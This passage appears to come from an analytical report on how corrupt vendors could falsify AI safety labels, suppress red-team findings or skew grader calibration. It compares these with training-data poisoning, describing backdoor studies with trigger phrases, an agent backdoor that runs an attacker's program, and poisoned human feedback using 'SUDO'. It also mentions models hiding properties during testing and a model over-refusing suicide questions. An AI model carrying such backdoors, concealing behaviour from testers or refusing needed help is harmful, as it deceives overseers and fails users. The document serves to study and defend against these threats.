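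Vendors also need a rule for cases where raters disagree, and that rule can affect the violation rate more than the choice of rater does. Two people in Mishra and colleagues' study labelled the same 1,050 responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 972, which means both marked 93 responses as harmful and only one of them marked another 78. Counting all 78 disputed responses as safe would give a violation rate of 8.9%, while counting them all as harmful would give 16.3%. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 responses, so a rule that always settled disputes the same way could decide more than a quarter of the verdicts.

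An average can hide a serious weakness even when every label is correct. Suppose the 2,000 responses cover 20 topics, with 100 responses each, and the model breaks the policy eight times on self-harm and on no other topic. Its overall rate is 0.4%, which passes, but its rate on self-harm is 8%. A vendor can also lower the overall rate by adding harmless questions. If a test has 20 violations in 2,000 responses, adding 2,001 responses to harmless questions lowers the rate from 1% to just under 0.5%.

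The violation rate also depends on whether the vendor counts responses or conversations. If the 2,000 responses come from 200 conversations of ten turns each, and 20 of the conversations contain one violation each, the rate is 1% per response but 10% per conversation. Anthropic recommends failing a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation, according to Business Standard. If a vendor reports only a single percentage, the developer may not know which rate it is.

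### How much honest raters disagree

Honest raters often disagree about safety, as they do about which answer is better, so a doubtful label is weak evidence that a rater was dishonest. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks on Anthropic's early models and grade how successfully the attacker had made the model say something bad. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the original attacker counted as a fourth rater, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the grades to yes or no. Without the attacker, the yes-or-no figure rose to 0.55.

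More recent results vary widely, largely with the difficulty of the cases. In *SalamahBench* (2026), two annotators deciding whether Arabic prompts were harmful reached a kappa of 0.82. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people graded models' responses, and their agreement on a similar measure was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for Pixtral 12B. They disagreed about Pixtral's responses most noticeably at the harmful end of the scale.

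Raters agree less when researchers look for hard cases. Agreement was 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which used prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. *DisaBench* reports an average of 0.31 for whether a response was harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found agreement of 0.24 among 637 people rating AI-generated images, which the researchers had picked because earlier raters were split over them. An ordinary safety test would contain fewer hard cases. However, a compromised vendor can choose which violations to relabel, and it would make sense to choose the ones that honest people disagree about.

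Using experts does not necessarily make ratings reliable. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to people describing mental-health problems. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and a calibrated scoring guide, yet their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged and the third gave more weight to culture. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

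A vendor could exploit such differences by choosing lenient raters, even if those raters answer sincerely. Rastogi and colleagues found that women tended to rate the images as more harmful than men did, and that Black raters tended to rate them as more harmful than white raters did. These differences were modest, but they can be large on single items. For example, *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image of a person with schizophrenia that some demographic groups scored as mostly not harmful and others as completely harmful.

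The falsified labels in the 2,000-response example would not stand out against this background. Their kappa with the correct labels is 0.62, while Mishra and colleagues' two annotators, whom nobody suspects of dishonesty, had a kappa of 0.66 with each other. All 11 false labels lean towards "safe", but honest disagreement can be lopsided too. Of the 78 responses on which those annotators disagreed, one annotator called 68 harmful and the other called the remaining ten harmful. A lenient rater should be lenient towards every model, while a bribed one may favour a single client's. A developer can see this difference only if the same raters judge several models.

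After annotators agreed well on a sample of 500 prompts, *SalamahBench* used only one annotator for each of the remaining 10,254. That was a reasonable way for the researchers to save work, but if a vendor did the same, its client would have no second opinion to compare for most of the labels.

### Human labels that calibrate an automated grader

Developers now use automated graders for much of their safety rating, but this doesn't necessarily remove the need for vendors. A developer still needs human labels to choose a grader, to set the score at which a response counts as a violation, and to estimate how often the grader is wrong.

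Graders often get safety labels wrong. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI models disagreed on the safety labels for 10% to 20% of samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 responses to harmful requests, all flagged by one automated judge, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average when tested on a balanced set of these responses. The researchers had picked difficult material, so graders probably do better in an ordinary test.

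Labelbox, an outside vendor, supplied 4,272 of the researchers' human labels, using workers who had passed a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful. That agreement rate is reassuring when about a fifth of the responses are harmful. If only 1% were, the vendor could have labeled every response safe and passed the same check.

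Graders also miss harm. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), an automated judge graded 270 responses and passed 26 that safety experts considered harmful. The paper's other figures imply about 195 violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The paper describes this as one violation in ten, but 26 is a tenth of all the responses. A developer that corrected its results using the published rate would make its model look slightly safer than it was.

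With dishonest labels, the error can be much larger. Suppose a developer runs an automated grader on 200,000 responses, of which 1% are violations. The grader catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, so it flags 0.8% of the responses. To measure the grader's errors, the developer buys human labels for another 1,000 responses, 100 of which are violations. If the labels are honest, the developer finds that the grader's sensitivity is 80% and divides 0.8% by 80% to get a corrected violation rate of 1%.

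Now suppose the vendor takes four of the violations that the grader caught and labels them safe. They look like false alarms, and the grader's false-alarm rate appears to be four in 904, or 0.44%. Its sensitivity appears to be 76 out of 96, or 79%. The correction becomes

(0.8% − 0.44%) / (79% − 0.44%) ≈ 0.45%

Four false labels have lowered the estimate for 200,000 responses from 1% to below the threshold. The correction subtracts false alarms from an already small rate, so a small error in estimating the false alarms has a large effect on the corrected rate.

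A careful developer could notice that the estimate is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues also give a formula for its range of uncertainty, which in this case runs from zero to nearly 1%. The developer can narrow that range only by collecting more human labels, since extra machine ratings don't reduce uncertainty about the grader's errors. But the range accounts only for chance. Like most such methods, Lee and colleagues' method treats the human labels as correct, so more labels from the same dishonest vendor would narrow the range without correcting the estimate.

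Bad labels can also distort later tests. If raters call borderline answers safe, the developer may raise the score at which its grader reports a violation, and the grader will then pass more borderline answers from every later model. Even uncorrupted labels are risky to reuse, because a grader may make different mistakes on different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on exam questions with known answers and corrected both scores using labels from only one of the models. In one subject, the corrected scores put the worse model ahead with high statistical confidence.

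### Making a safe model look dangerous

A vendor might also want to inflate the violation rate, perhaps because a rival has paid it to delay the client's model or because it hopes to sell more testing. This takes even fewer false labels. If the model's true rate is 0.3%, or six violations in 2,000 responses, the vendor can mark four of the 1,994 safe responses as violations, which raises the rate to 0.5% and makes the model fail.

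Inflation is easier to catch, however. The developer has a reason to read every reported violation, since it will want to fix them, and here there are only ten. Finding the 11 hidden violations in the earlier example would take far more reading, because they are among 1,991 responses marked safe.

A clever vendor would pick responses that look bad at first glance. In *SARSteer* (2025), an AI judge marked 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe but missed only three of 186 unsafe ones. In all 43, the model refused the request and then added something related but harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a lawful alternative. A vendor that called such answers violations might just seem strict.

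If the developer believes the ratings and trains the model to avoid similar answers, the model may start refusing harmless requests. Business Standard reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply that directs them to human help. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about this kind of response, so a vendor could push a model towards refusal with ratings that a cautious clinician might sincerely give. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, which should reveal the problem unless the same vendor rates both.

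## How can a red-team report hide a failure?

When raters check 2,000 responses for safety, the developer has all 2,000 and can pay someone else to check any of them again. A red-team report contains only the failures that the testers chose to write up. The developer can repeat a reported conversation to see whether the model fails again, but has nothing to repeat if a tester leaves a failure out. The report then looks just like one from a team that searched hard and found nothing.

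### What testers hand over

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI ran its outside red-teaming at the time. OpenAI's staff usually chose which areas to test first, and the outside experts then helped to narrow or widen the list. Testers recorded their findings, usually in a set format: the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the type of harm, a risk level (such as low, medium or high), and notes on how they chose that level. OpenAI then decided which examples broke its policies and whether it needed new policies.

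OpenAI also used testers' prompts to create automated tests. Testers of DALL-E 3, an image generator, found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts based on the ones they wrote. A suppressed failure could therefore affect later models too, because the developer would lack the automated test that might have caught it.

Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations of red-teaming, including its cost, the strain on testers and the risk that testers will use their early access to get ahead in research or business. They do not list the risk that a tester will conceal findings. But at a workshop in October 2024, Ahmad said that the field lacked clear frameworks showing which outside evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

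Practice has varied since then. Anthropic received summaries of first findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Google DeepMind collected raw data on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raw data give a vendor less room to hide a failure, but there can be far too much for anyone to read. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran a public contest in which thousands of people attacked AI agents, many of which could use simulated software tools. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models. At two minutes each, reading the successes would take one person about a year of full-time work, and reading every attempt about thirty years. The organisers relied on automated judging, and AISI staff reviewed appeals by hand. The developers that sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks.

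A vendor's private test is usually much smaller, but it can still take weeks to read. At ten minutes a scenario, one person would need about nine weeks to read the 2,170 scenarios in Microsoft's internal programme for MAI-Thinking-1. A developer with a launch date will probably read the vendor's summary and the worst examples, and perhaps have a program search the rest.

### Withheld, understated, never sought or too vague

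A vendor can withhold a failure it finds. A tester can leave it out of the write-up, or a manager can delete it from the draft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit their attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. A participant could have hidden a success by not submitting it, although the organisers would still have had a copy of the conversation. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may also have a copy of a withheld failure, but it would have to find that copy among thousands of other conversations.

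The vendor can instead report the failure but understate it, by lowering the risk level or calling it rare. A low rating is as easy to defend here as in a safety test. However, the developer has the conversation, so it can rate the harm itself and rerun the prompt to see how often the model fails. A vendor can also make failures look rarer by adding weak attacks, just as adding harmless questions to a safety test lowers the violation rate.

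A vendor can more easily deny hiding a failure if it never tests where the failure is likely to be, because there is then no hidden transcript for anyone to discover later. For example, a vendor that tested MAI-Thinking-1 only in English could truthfully have said that it found none of the failures the model had in other languages. A vendor could also assign a difficult area to inexperienced staff or have them stop after a few attempts. The Frontier Model Forum explains that outside assessors choose their own methods in open-ended assessments. This helps them notice things the developer missed, but it also lets a dishonest vendor control where its testers look.

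Honest evaluators can also reach unsupported conclusions through choices that their readers never see. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that reword a benchmark's questions to test whether it measures what it is meant to measure. When they checked their own audit of five benchmarks and two models in *Auditing the Audit*, none of the results met their standard for confirmation. A vendor could make similar choices on purpose. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions that would make this harder, such as which threat the exercise covers, what blind spots the team may have and whether anyone could reconstruct the work. A developer should probably get the answers before testing begins, when the vendor does not yet know what it would need to avoid.

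Finally, a vendor can report a failure in too little detail for the developer to fix it. "The model sometimes helps with fraud if the user is persistent" may be true, but it gives an engineer little to act on and lets the vendor claim later that it gave a warning. Ahmad and colleagues expected good documentation to become harder as conversations grew longer and models used more tools. More recently, OpenAI has pointed out that models now keep track of information over many steps. To repeat a failure in such a system, a developer may need the files, tool settings and exact model version.

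A red-team report can easily leave out which snapshot of the model the testers used. More than 100 outside testers worked on various snapshots of GPT-4o over several months, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. If a report does not identify the snapshot, the developer may fail to reproduce the problem and assume that later training fixed it.

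A vendor also has a good excuse for being vague, because a detailed description of an attack could help criminals if it leaked. There is also no established reporting procedure that a vague report would violate. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that software testers had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that he reported AI flaws ad hoc.

### Invented and exaggerated failures

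A vendor that wants to make a model look dangerous has a harder job, because it has to give the developer something to check. The developer can rerun the reported conversation on the same version of the model with the same settings. One failed repeat proves little, because models give different answers on different runs, but several can be convincing. If an attack really worked half the time, as a vendor claimed, ten attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand times.

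An invented failure is harder to disprove if the vendor says it is rare. If the vendor claims that an attack works once in 100 attempts, the developer needs about 300 unsuccessful repeats to reject the claim at 95% confidence. That many repeats are easy to run for a single prompt but hard to run for a long task involving several tools. An honest claim can also fail to repeat because the tester's setup differed from the developer's. For example, OpenAI has reported that a mistake at Irregular gave models access to the public internet during tests that were meant to be isolated.

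Reproducing a reported failure helps less when the report exaggerates its severity. The developer can confirm that the model gave a certain answer, but people may still disagree about how much that answer would help a criminal. The developer can at least ask other experts to judge the answer, which it cannot do with a failure that nobody reported.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that one in five new models has a particular serious flaw, and that an honest team finds the flaw 80% of the time when it is there. Suppose too that nobody ever reports the flaw in a model that does not have it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has the flaw despite a clean report:

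P(flaw | clean report) = 0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

where d is the chance that an existing flaw gets into the report. For an honest team, d is 80%, and a clean report lowers the probability from 20% to 4.8%. If there is a 10% chance that the vendor suppresses what it finds, d falls to 72% and the probability is 6.5%. If the vendor always suppresses the flaw, the probability stays at 20%, and the developer has paid for a report that tells it nothing.

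The same calculation for 1,000 models looks like this.

| Vendor's behaviour | Chance that a flaw gets reported | Clean reports | Flawed models among them | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| 10% chance of suppression | 72% | 856 | 56 | 6.5% |
| Honest, but searches half as well | 40% | 920 | 120 | 13.0% |
| Always suppresses | 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

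These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often real vendors suppress findings. Still, the figures suggest that a poor search can mislead a developer more than a small risk of fraud. A vendor that steers its testers away from the flaw half the time does as much harm as one that finds the flaw but suppresses it half the time.

The difference between 4.8% and 6.5% is small, but it matters more if the developer buys further testing from the same vendor. With an honest vendor, a second independent campaign that also found nothing would lower the probability of the flaw to about 1%. If there is a 10% chance that the vendor's managers would suppress the flaw every time, two clean campaigns leave that probability at 3.3%, and no number of campaigns by that vendor could bring it below 2.4%.

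A single clean report is also weak evidence about the vendor's honesty. It raises the chance that these managers are suppressing findings from 10% to only about 12%. Ten clean reports on ten different models, each with the same 20% chance of a flaw, would raise it to about 39%. By then a developer ought to be suspicious, although the vendor may be honest and have found no flaws by chance.

### How much a clean result can prove

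Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a test result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares a riskier model, which produces harm at a rate p, with a safer one, whose rate in the main examples is half of p. The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(result | riskier model) / P(result | safer model)

To update a belief, a developer multiplies the odds that it has the riskier model by Λ. If n prompts produce no harmful responses, then

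Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A smaller Λ is more reassuring. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget.

Kaur proves two theorems about clean results. The first shows that a test of modest size is enough for fairly common harms. If the harm rate p is 1%, a clean result on 458 prompts cuts the odds that the model is the riskier one by a factor of ten. The second shows that no practical test is enough for very rare harms. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve those odds. Both theorems assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the rule for what counts as harm stays fixed, and neither models a dishonest tester. Applying them to real use also requires prompts that represent what users will ask.

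One can add dishonesty to the formula. If there is a 10% chance that the vendor reports a clean result whatever it finds, the ratio becomes

Λ = [0.1 + 0.9(1 − p)ⁿ] / [0.1 + 0.9(1 − p/2)ⁿ]

Kaur's pessimistic theorem still holds, because possible suppression can only make a clean result less informative. But the optimistic theorem no longer holds. With p at 1% and 520 prompts, a clean result from an honest tester cuts the odds that the model is the riskier one by a factor of nearly 14. With a 10% chance of suppression, it cuts them by a factor of only 1.6. A longer test does not solve the problem, because the reduction peaks at a factor of about 2.1, at around 285 prompts, and has almost vanished by 2,100. Even the safer model should fail about ten times in a test that long, so a clean result mainly suggests that someone removed the failures.

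Suppression also reverses one of Kaur's more surprising findings. At the same harm rate, with 520 prompts, an honest tester's clean result is stronger evidence for the safer model than a report of exactly one harmful response. One failure still favours the safer model, by a factor of about 6.8, because the riskier one should have failed about five times. If the vendor reports either everything or nothing, a 10% chance of suppression leaves the 6.8 unchanged but reduces the clean result's factor to 1.6. A report with one failure is then more reassuring than a report with none, so a clever vendor would probably leave in a few minor failures.

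Kaur extends the method to red-team campaigns. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has completed one trial rather than a hundred. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the campaign would produce harm from unsafe models than from safe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. A campaign that would succeed equally often against both provides no evidence about a model's safety when it fails. Kaur therefore considers attack success rates a poor measure of evidence, citing *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examined when such rates can count as measurements of safety.

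Testers can estimate how often a red-team campaign would succeed against an unsafe model by running it on a reference model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that developers often build such models but almost never report the success rate. A dishonest vendor could pass this check by reporting the fault in the reference model and leaving it out of the report on the real one, so the check is useful only if the vendor cannot tell which model is the reference.

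Kaur's account of reproduced failures is more convincing. If the developer's own checks would wrongly confirm 1% of false reports, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the model can fail that way by about 100, so the developer does not need to trust whoever found it.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, discuss laws that expect developers to show that a model has no hidden objectives or catastrophic abilities. They argue that even good testing of a model's behaviour cannot establish this, because a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it.

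Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that cannot support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the model access implicitly needed for the evidence a law calls for and the access outside testers can get. They rate access on a five-step scale, from asking the model questions, through reading documents about it and inspecting its internal workings, to inspection by a state. For each of the seven laws and other governance documents they examined most closely, testers lacked enough access for at least one claim. Some of these ratings are matters of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries in their full list against the original legal text.

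They say that they are not accusing testers of fraud, but their main argument also applies to fraud. A vendor that hides a failure produces the same report as a vendor that found none. If nobody else can repeat the search, a clean report is also fragile by their definition.

The audit gap is less useful here because it measures access, not honesty. A developer could close the gap by giving a vendor full access, and the vendor could still omit what it found. Seth and Sankarapu also consider behavioural tests sufficient both to show that a model has a capability and to show that its bias stays within a limit. If the tester is dishonest, the developer can still confirm a capability by reproducing it, but a limit on bias is reliable only if the tester counted every failure.

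The proposed pilot scheme would offer more protection. A verifier would try to reproduce the developer's evidence using the developer's published code and thresholds fixed in advance, then publish the result whether or not it supported the developer. This would prevent either side from dropping an unwelcome result. A dishonest verifier could still falsify the record, but another verifier could run the same procedure and compare the results.

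### Will somebody else find it?

Hiding a failure is pointless if another team, or one of the model's users, will find it anyway, and this was probably true of most failures in the 2025 contest. Participants broke every model many times on all 44 forbidden behaviours, with an average of about 64 successes for each combination of model and behaviour. The five leading testers each recorded 924 unique successes, which equals 44 behaviours multiplied by 21 models, so all five may have broken nearly everything available to them. If one of them had taken a bribe to stay silent, the sponsors would have lost very little. The organisers also paid $171,800 in prizes, which gave participants a reason to report what they found.

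Later contests give people more chances to find common weaknesses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of another Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026. A vendor would struggle to hide a common failure if its client's model took part in a contest before the model was released.

The reply is weaker when finding the failure takes rare expertise. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can assess leading models rigorously and securely. Even honest teams miss failures, and *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that various faults in general-purpose models have gone undetected during red-teaming.

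A second team's value depends on how likely it is to find the particular flaw. In the Bayes example, suppose the vendor always suppresses the flaw, but the developer also hires an honest team that finds it 80% of the time. If both reports are clean, the probability of a flaw is 4.8%, the same as with one honest team. If the second team has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability is still about 18%.

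Users may find the flaw eventually, but only after the developer has made its decision. Someone who discovers how to get help with a crime has a good reason to keep quiet about it. A user's report may not expose the vendor either, because the honest team in the example misses one flaw in five, and a dishonest vendor can claim that it honestly missed this one. The developer would learn more by comparing what two teams found, especially if the vendor kept missing failures that the other team found easily. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards only "where possible and relevant".

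## How does corrupting an evaluation differ from poisoning training data?

A vendor that leaves a failure out of its report doesn't change the model. The omission causes harm only if the developer relies on the report, for example by releasing the model or choosing it over a safer checkpoint.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from to change how the model itself behaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word or situation, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so the developer has little reason to suspect anything.

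### What a false result can choose

In information theory, one bit is enough to choose between two options, so a false result can contribute at most one bit to a developer's decision about whether to release a model. If the developer is choosing among k checkpoints, the limit is log₂(k) bits, which is three bits for eight checkpoints and about ten for a thousand.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies language models trained with random rewards, includes a proof of this limit. Once the k candidates exist, the chooser adds only the winner's number, which is between 1 and k and so carries at most log₂(k) bits.

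It follows that choosing cannot make a very rare property common. If honest training gives each checkpoint some property with probability q, then

P(chosen checkpoint has the property) ≤ kq

because at least one of the k checkpoints must already have it. Suppose that one checkpoint in a million happened to obey a particular secret phrase, which is surely far too generous. A vendor whose scores decided between eight checkpoints could raise the chance of releasing such a model to eight in a million at most. An attacker who wants a specific backdoor therefore has to get it into the model some other way.

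Common flaws are much easier to select. If each checkpoint independently has a one-in-five chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of eight has it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Choosing one of the eight takes only three bits, but a vendor that could tell which checkpoints were flawed could use that choice to raise the chance of a flawed release from 20% to 83%. The real figure would probably be lower, because checkpoints of the same model tend to share their flaws.

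Corrupting a single bit of an evaluation's result can also let through a model that someone else has backdoored. If an honest red team would have found the trigger, a vendor that suppresses the finding helps the attack succeed without touching the training data.

The limit covers only the choice itself. Vendors usually hand over much more than the name of a winner, including scores by topic, examples of bad answers and whole conversations. If the developer uses that material to change the model, the vendor can have more influence than log₂(k) bits.

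### How much poison a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The team came from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

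The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, making the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The attacker in this experiment could also convey far more information than a vendor choosing among checkpoints. Each document contained at least 400 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, or about 17.6 bits per token. Across 250 documents, that is more than 1.7 million bits. Teaching a model to write gibberish takes hardly any of this information, but another attacker could use it to describe a precise behaviour.

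The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, although there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web pages.

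Later results support the finding for simple behaviours. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) used fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and found that between 20 and 50 poisoned examples were enough to make models answer "Sure" to almost any harmful request with the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two sizes of the same model and found that the larger one needed fewer poisoned examples.

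Backdoors that are more useful to an attacker seem to need much more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that Souly and colleagues taught their models only to write gibberish, and that the largest was far smaller than a leading model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous backdoor in agents they built to type commands into a computer. They poisoned the original training text so that a trigger would make an agent download and run an attacker's program. The poison was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, that stated the rule linking the trigger to this action as a fact.

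When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model tested ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of symbols. In a single training run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. It worked on 0.8% in a run with twenty times as many, so these low figures are noisy.

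Whether poisoning works can depend on the clean examples in the training set as well as the number of poisoned ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. It did so only when the training set also included clean examples. In training sets of 30,000, the backdoor worked most often (58.7% of the time) when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it failed completely when all of them were. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

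### A dishonest rater in the training process

The study closest to the case of a corrupt vendor is *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which considers a hypothetical dishonest annotator in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The dishonest annotator writes harmful requests ending in a secret word, "SUDO", and always picks the more harmful answer.

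They simulated this on about 42,500 of Anthropic's published comparisons. Poisoning 212 of them (0.5%) was enough to corrupt the reward model. On requests with the secret word, the smaller of the two models they tested scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of pairs, down from 73%. Its accuracy on ordinary requests didn't fall.

The main model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor reached it only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. It then worked on harmful requests and topics that were not in the training data. A narrower backdoor, limited to requests about murder, needed 3%. Rando and Tramèr thought the training process might resist small amounts of poison because it already has to cope with honest annotators who disagree. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts to train both models, so a careful developer might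 be harder to attack.

They also concluded that the percentage of poisoned comparisons mattered more than the number, whereas Souly and colleagues found the reverse. The two teams studied different kinds of training, and Souly and colleagues did not test human preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need to add a large number of false preferences. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many false preferences an attack through a preference-data vendor would need.

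### Why the numbers are not comparable

Comparing poisoned documents with false ratings by count or by percentage doesn't mean much. The false ratings were fewer, since 36 flipped verdicts gave one of two equally popular models a significant lead and 11 relabelled responses got an unsafe model past its threshold, compared with 250 poisoned documents. But the poisoned documents were only 0.00016% of the training data, while the flipped verdicts were 2.8% of all verdicts, a share more than 17,000 times larger.

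A vendor succeeds in corrupting an evaluation when the result crosses a threshold, and anyone can calculate how many ratings that takes from the size of the test, the true result and the threshold. Nobody can yet calculate how many poisoned documents will install a backdoor. Researchers have to train models to find out, and the answer depends on what they want the backdoor to make the model do. The amount of poison needed also follows a different pattern when the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that this damage grew with the percentage of poisoned text, and they used larger percentages than backdoor studies do.

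Access matters at least as much. A vendor already controls every verdict it sells, so changing 36 of them may take an afternoon. Somebody who posts 250 documents on the web has to hope that the developer collects them and that no filter removes them. But the vendor has to repeat its fraud for each new model, while poisoned text may affect every model trained on it.

| | False evaluation | Poisoned training data |
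|---|---|---|
| What it can cause | A wrong choice among existing models | A new behaviour, including a backdoor |
| Items needed | Depends on the true result and the threshold | Depends on the behaviour and the training |
| Reach beyond those items | None, unless the developer reuses the ratings | Often extends to prompts unlike the poisoned ones |
| Duration | Until the developer tests the model honestly and acts | Can survive later training |
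| Evidence | Responses that others can rate again, but nothing for a withheld finding | Poisoned examples and an altered model, both hard to search |
| Repair | Correct the result and reconsider the decision | Remove the poison and retrain, or limit what the model can do |

The two attacks differ greatly in how long their effects last. After Hu and colleagues poisoned the original training text, they trained their models on clean data in three further stages. The attack's success rate barely changed: it was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues did find that more clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German, but how quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they couldn't explain why.

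A poisoned model can also pass an honest test. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and the poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of harmless tasks. So an attacker with a good backdoor may not need a corrupt evaluator. The developer usually has the response behind a false rating and can ask somebody else to judge it, but has to guess the trigger to find a backdoor.

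If the developer does find out, a false evaluation is easier to fix than poisoned training data, at least before release. The model is unchanged, so the developer can test it again and choose another checkpoint. Repairing a poisoned model may mean finding a few hundred documents among billions and repeating months of training. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, or to confine the agent where it can do little damage. The difference shrinks after release, because people may already have used a bad model to do harm, and a developer that has published a model for download can't take it back.

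### Evaluations that become training data

The two attacks are distinct only as long as the developer keeps its evaluations out of training. Reward models are trained on side-by-side verdicts, so a developer that has paid for verdicts to evaluate a model has an obvious reason to train on them too. If it does, a false verdict first distorts a win rate and then helps shape the next model.

According to its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI used vendors' preference data to train the model's reward model. The reward model reads a group of answers side by side and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each. The reward for an answer is the probability that it deserves a 5. Microsoft does not say that it added the verdicts from Surge's 1,276-task comparison to this data.

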